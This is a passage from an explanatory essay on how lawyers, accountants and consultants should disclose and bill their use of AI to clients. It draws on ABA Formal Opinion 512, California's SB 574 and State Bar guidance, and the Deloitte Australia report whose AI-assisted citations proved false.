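Moffatt could afford to claim because the tribunal charged little and didn't require a lawyer, but the decision came almost 15 months after the first refund request. If the emails, forms and submissions took twenty hours, and Moffatt could have earned C$30 an hour instead, the time was worth C$600, nearly as much as the damages. Clients with small losses can share these costs by suing together, but someone first has to discover that the same fault harmed them all.

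Liability therefore replaces some kinds of transparency better than others. Moffatt didn't need an explanation of the chatbot, only a record of what it said and the correct policy to compare it with. A borrower would need to know that a model was involved, what data it used and how its results differed between groups. A court-appointed expert could examine the model itself.

Businesses can also insure themselves against claims. An insurer that must pay for a lender's mistakes has good reason to test the lender's model before setting a premium, and can demand access that no borrower would get. But the premium depends on the claims the insurer expects to pay, so the insurer has no financial reason to object if a model overcharges thousands of borrowers who never find out.

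## When the client pays for professional advice

A company that hires a tax adviser is in a stronger position than a borrower a bank has turned down, because the adviser works for the company and the company can hire someone else. But the company is paying for judgement it can't supply itself, so it may not notice if the advice comes from a language model rather than the adviser.

Lawyers, accountants and financial advisers generally owe their clients competence, confidentiality and candour. An adviser who sends out an unchecked AI draft may be giving incompetent advice. Pasting the client's accounts into a public chatbot breaches confidentiality, and letting the client believe that a senior partner worked out the answer isn't candid. Management consultants usually need no licence, so their clients depend more on the contract for protection.

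Professionals have always delegated work. Clients know that a trainee may have drafted the partner's letter, and most don't mind. But the trainee must also keep the client's secrets, can explain the draft a month later and is normally listed on the bill, whereas an AI model's work may be billed as hours worked by a person.

### When lawyers must tell clients

The American Bar Association (ABA), the main national association of American lawyers, set out its view in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. Lawyers don't have to disclose every use of generative AI, but they must tell the client in any of these situations:

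- The client asks.
- The engagement agreement or the client's own guidelines require it.
- The lawyer wants to enter information about the client's case into a tool that might expose it, which requires informed consent.
- The output will influence a significant decision, for instance through a forecast of how a trial will end.
- The use of AI affects how the lawyer calculates the fee or whether the fee is reasonable.

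Consent is informed only if the lawyer explains the risks of the tool, so a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough. The law firm Katten notes that ABA opinions are persuasive but not binding, and that state bars may differ. Florida's bar recommends that lawyers get the client's consent before giving any confidential information to an outside AI program.

The duty concerning significant decisions matters most to clients, but a professional can easily avoid it without meaning to. A lawyer who gets a settlement figure from a model and then recommends it may believe the figure only confirmed what they already thought.

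California's governor has since signed SB 574, on 30 September 2026, and it should take effect on 1 January 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), lawyers may not delegate the practice of law to generative AI or enter confidential information into a system that unauthorised people can access. They must take reasonable steps to verify the AI's output and tell the court about AI use in every document they submit. The new section on lawyers' use of AI does not require them to tell the client, who may see the notice in a court filing but gets none with advice that never reaches a court.

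The act doesn't define delegation. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes a ban on "fully handing over core legal work", such as drafting briefs. The ban therefore probably allows a lawyer to rework a model's draft, but not to sign one unread.

The State Bar of California, which licenses the state's lawyers, approved new guidance in May 2026 that partly fills the gap. Mohebbi and Brewer's *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (2026) contains the text. Lawyers must *consider* telling clients that they intend to use AI, how they will use it, and its benefits and risks. A lawyer who considers this but decides against it may still comply. But lawyers have to follow any client instructions that restrict AI, and supervise a system more closely the more it can do on its own. They can't let an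 AI agent give legal advice or file a document without reviewing its work.

The State Bar of California also plans to add a comment on AI to its rule about communicating with clients. *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (State Bar of California, 2026) summarises the June version, in which what a lawyer should tell a client depends partly on how novel the technology is and how sophisticated the client is. Sophisticated clients need less explanation but are also more likely to ask, so the comment would mainly help those who wouldn't think of asking. It is not yet in force, since the State Bar's *Public Comment* page lists a consultation on the amendments that runs until 12 January 2027.

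In a public statement of May 2024, the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, told firms serving retail investors to be transparent about the role of AI in investment decisions and to disclose when a client is dealing with a chatbot. EU rules also let an automated system produce the recommendation, as long as the firm remains responsible for whether the investment suits the client. A Californian lawyer, by contrast, may not delegate to AI in this way but often doesn't have to disclose using it. The EU's approach seems better for someone with modest savings who wants a standard fund and can't afford a human adviser. It would suit an unusual legal dispute less well, because there may be few similar cases to test the system on.

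### How many clients know

Many clients don't know whether their advisers use AI. In early 2025, Thomson Reuters surveyed about 1,700 professionals, some of them in corporate legal departments that hire outside law firms. About seven in ten of these clients did not know whether their firms used generative AI, and more than half wanted them to. So at least a fifth must have wanted their firms to use it without knowing whether they did.

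Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to lawyers and accountants, so it benefits from evidence that clients want them. The survey is nearly two years old, and a client can want a firm to use AI without wanting to know when it does. Corporate lawyers understand the work and can read a draft critically, so they are a poor guide to what someone going through a divorce would want.

Asking the firm may not settle the matter either, because partners don't always know when their staff have used AI.

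### The Deloitte report

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, under which jobseekers can lose welfare payments for missing their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Part of the job was to check the system's code against the law it was supposed to apply.

Deloitte asked to use AI to analyse the code and gave the department a proposal covering the tools, the risks and the safeguards. The department agreed to a system based on ChatGPT that ran in its own cloud account. But according to a letter from Deloitte that the Australian Department of Finance released, the firm's team also used ChatGPT and an in-house tool at the end of the project for two "publishing related tasks": shortening a summary of a court case, and completing and formatting the citations.

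Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited two books and an article that apparently did not exist, and gave a real article the wrong title. A journalist told the department that Deloitte had used this real article to support principles for designing software, when the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. According to Fortune (2025), the report also contained a fabricated quote from a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media, the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2025).

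The department asked for an explanation on 22 August. Deloitte's staff apologised and blamed poorly transcribed citations. On 2 September, Deloitte told the Department of Finance, which runs the government's panel of consultants, that AI tools had produced the errors and that it had already told the employment department this. A deputy secretary denied it, writing in letters released by the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations that Deloitte had "at no point" attributed the errors to AI. The deputy secretary also noted that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI, and demanded that it return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's original value.

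Deloitte's account of its checking also changed. In September it said staff had reviewed the AI output and missed some errors. In October its chief executive sent the department an apology, accepting that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

Deloitte has stood by its findings, and they may well be right, since false citations don't affect whether the code has a fault. But the department couldn't confirm the findings without redoing much of the work. Citations are among the few parts of a consultant's report that an outsider can easily check, so when they turn out to be false, a client has reason to doubt the parts it can't check.

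The Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections to the already corrected report on 3 February 2026. Deloitte's September list of changes mentioned an added note about the AI system that the department had approved, but no note about the tools behind the errors.

### Four uses of AI

Suppose a company asks a tax adviser whether to sell a warehouse this year or next. What the adviser should tell the company depends on how much of the answer comes from the AI.

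| What the AI does | What the adviser owes the client |
|---|---|
| Checks spelling | Neither notice nor consent |
| Finds sources | No notice if the adviser reads them and searches elsewhere too; otherwise notice |
| Drafts the advice | Notice before the work starts |
| Chooses the recommendation | Consent, where the law allows it at all |

In each case, the adviser also needs consent before putting the company's confidential information into a tool that might expose it. Checking a document's spelling on a public website can do more harm than drafting it on a secure system.

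**Spelling** checks don't change the adviser's reasoning, so the company would learn nothing useful from a notice about them. The Deloitte case shows that advisers can put too much in this category. The team thought of its second task as formatting, but a tool that completes a citation has to supply missing facts, and it can make them up. An adviser should therefore judge a task by what the tool can change, and treat it as more than a spelling check if the tool can alter a figure or a footnote.

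Using AI for **finding sources** is a harder case. If a model suggests five tax rulings and the adviser reads all five, the company still gets a person's judgement of real rulings, but the model may have missed a sixth that would have changed the answer. An adviser who also searches a legal database guards against this as well as advisers ever have. An adviser who relies on the model alone should tell the company, which can then decide whether to pay for a second search.

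Drafting matters more because a fluent draft can persuade the person checking it, and people often miss errors in AI suggestions. A useful test is whether the adviser could have told the company the answer before opening the draft. If so, the model only wrote up a person's decision, as a secretary might, and telling the company about the model is little more than a courtesy. If not, the adviser is closer to a reviewer, and the company should know that before it agrees to the fee.

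When an AI system chooses the recommendation, it replaces the adviser's judgment that the company thought it was buying, so a notice in small print isn't enough. The adviser should explain what the system decides, what a person still does and how well the system has performed on similar questions. The company might sensibly agree, particularly if the system has a better record than the adviser. A California lawyer could not offer this choice, because the ban on delegating legal practice applies even if the client consents.

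Disclosure does not require a notice with every letter, although professionals may object that it would because AI is now part of so many ordinary tools. Mohebbi and Brewer point out that legal research and document review systems often contain AI that nobody labels as such, but most of those uses belong in the first two rows of the table. For the rest, an adviser can explain the usual practice once, in the engagement letter, and write again only before going beyond it. Honest advisers may still lose some clients by disclosing their use of AI, so professional bodies should require everyone to give notice.

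### Fees when AI saves time

Suppose the tax opinion used to take ten hours at €200 an hour, and now takes one hour to prompt a model and three to check the result. An hourly bill should fall from €2,000 to €800. Under the ABA's opinion and California's guidance, lawyers who charge by the hour may bill only for time they actually spent, including time writing prompts and reviewing output.

The adviser loses €1,200 by working faster, which is a poor incentive. A fixed fee of €1,200 would share the gain. The company would save €800, and the adviser would earn €300 for each of the four hours instead of €200. But if the adviser skipped two of the three hours of checking, they would earn €600 an hour, and the company would receive a document that looked much the same. A fixed fee for AI-assisted work should therefore come with a specific promise about checking.

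The American Bar Association (ABA) says in Formal Opinion 512 that charging the same fixed fee as before may be unreasonable if AI makes the work much faster. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* calls the opinion's handling of fees its "most problematic aspect". A client who gets the right answer at an agreed price arguably has no cause to complain that it took twenty minutes. That argument is fair to a company that compared three quotes, but less fair to a client who accepted the price because they expected the work to take two days.

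California's guidance lets lawyers account for the time AI saves when they set competitive fixed fees, but says fee agreements should make clear how far AI affects the rates. General AI subscriptions are overheads, like a library, and lawyers should cover them from their fees. A lawyer can pass on the cost of a specialised tool used for one client's case if the agreement clearly provides for it, but can't add a markup without the client's informed written consent.

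Clients who forbid AI may pay more. The Australian Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) warns agencies that excluding AI could make projects slower and more expensive. A client who is unsure could ask for two quotes, one with AI and one without.

### What a business client can demand

A large client can write its own rules on AI into the contract. The Australian government has model clauses for this, which the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* dates to 17 March 2025. That was before Deloitte delivered its report but almost three months after it started work, too late for the original order. The clauses aren't mandatory, though the lawyers Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025) expect other customers to copy at least parts of them.

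The government has also changed the forms that agencies use to hire consultants. The Australian Department of Finance says in an email about the new templates that an agency must now either consent to AI or refuse it. If it consents, the consultant may use only the systems that the agency has approved, must check their output and must keep detailed records. A government plan reported by the Oberon Review would add a clause making consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they used generative AI.

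A business client could ask for six terms.

| Term | What it protects against | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted uses | AI doing work the client never agreed to | Staff misread or ignore the list |
| Sign-off by a named person | Work that nobody checked | The person signs without reading |
| Logs of AI use | Disputes about what the AI did | Staff use tools that keep no log |
| Notice of model changes | A new version that performs worse | The client doesn't test the new version |
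| Audit rights | False assurances about any of these | The client never uses them |
| Indemnity, a promise to cover losses | Paying for the adviser's mistakes | The contract or the law caps the amount |

Deloitte's client had agreed to one use of AI, and the team went beyond it, so a list of permitted uses isn't enough. A log might have shown on the first day that the team had used ChatGPT on the citations. The client should also decide how long the adviser must keep the records. The law firm Mallesons points out that under the model clauses, the supplier must provide them only while it is using AI to deliver the service. The clauses also extend the ban on prohibited systems to subcontractors, which matters if a consultant sends part of the work to another firm.

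A sign-off protects the client best if it commits the signer to something specific. "I have reviewed this report" is hard to disprove, but "I opened every source and confirmed that it supports the text" is false if even one cited source doesn't exist. Someone who has to sign the second statement is more likely to check the sources.

Clients need to be told about model changes mainly in continuing services, such as AI-assisted bookkeeping. A company that tested the system in January needs to know if the bookkeeper switches to another model in June, so it can repeat the test. For a single report, a record of which version the adviser used is enough.

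An indemnity may be worth less than it seems if the adviser's liability is limited. Deloitte's letters to the government, for example, carry a notice that a scheme under Australian professional standards law limits the firm's liability. A client should find out what limit applies to its contract and compare it with what a bad recommendation could cost.

The client can also withhold the last instalment until someone has checked a random sample of citations. The government's guide for agencies recommends paying in stages, but the employment department had already paid the last instalment and had to ask for it back. If 5% of the citations are false, checking 20 gives a 64% chance of finding at least one false citation (1 − 0.95²⁰), and checking 50 gives a 92% chance. Either check would take a junior employee a day or two at most.

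Someone paying €300 for a will can't negotiate any of this, and an audit would cost far more than the will. Many small businesses are in the same position. These clients depend on professional rules to provide what larger clients can get by contract, so it's a pity that California's lawyers need only consider telling clients that they use AI. Clients can still ask, before signing, whether the adviser will use AI, for what, and who will check it. Under the ABA's opinion, a lawyer has to answer, and an emailed answer would give the client written evidence if the answer later proved false.
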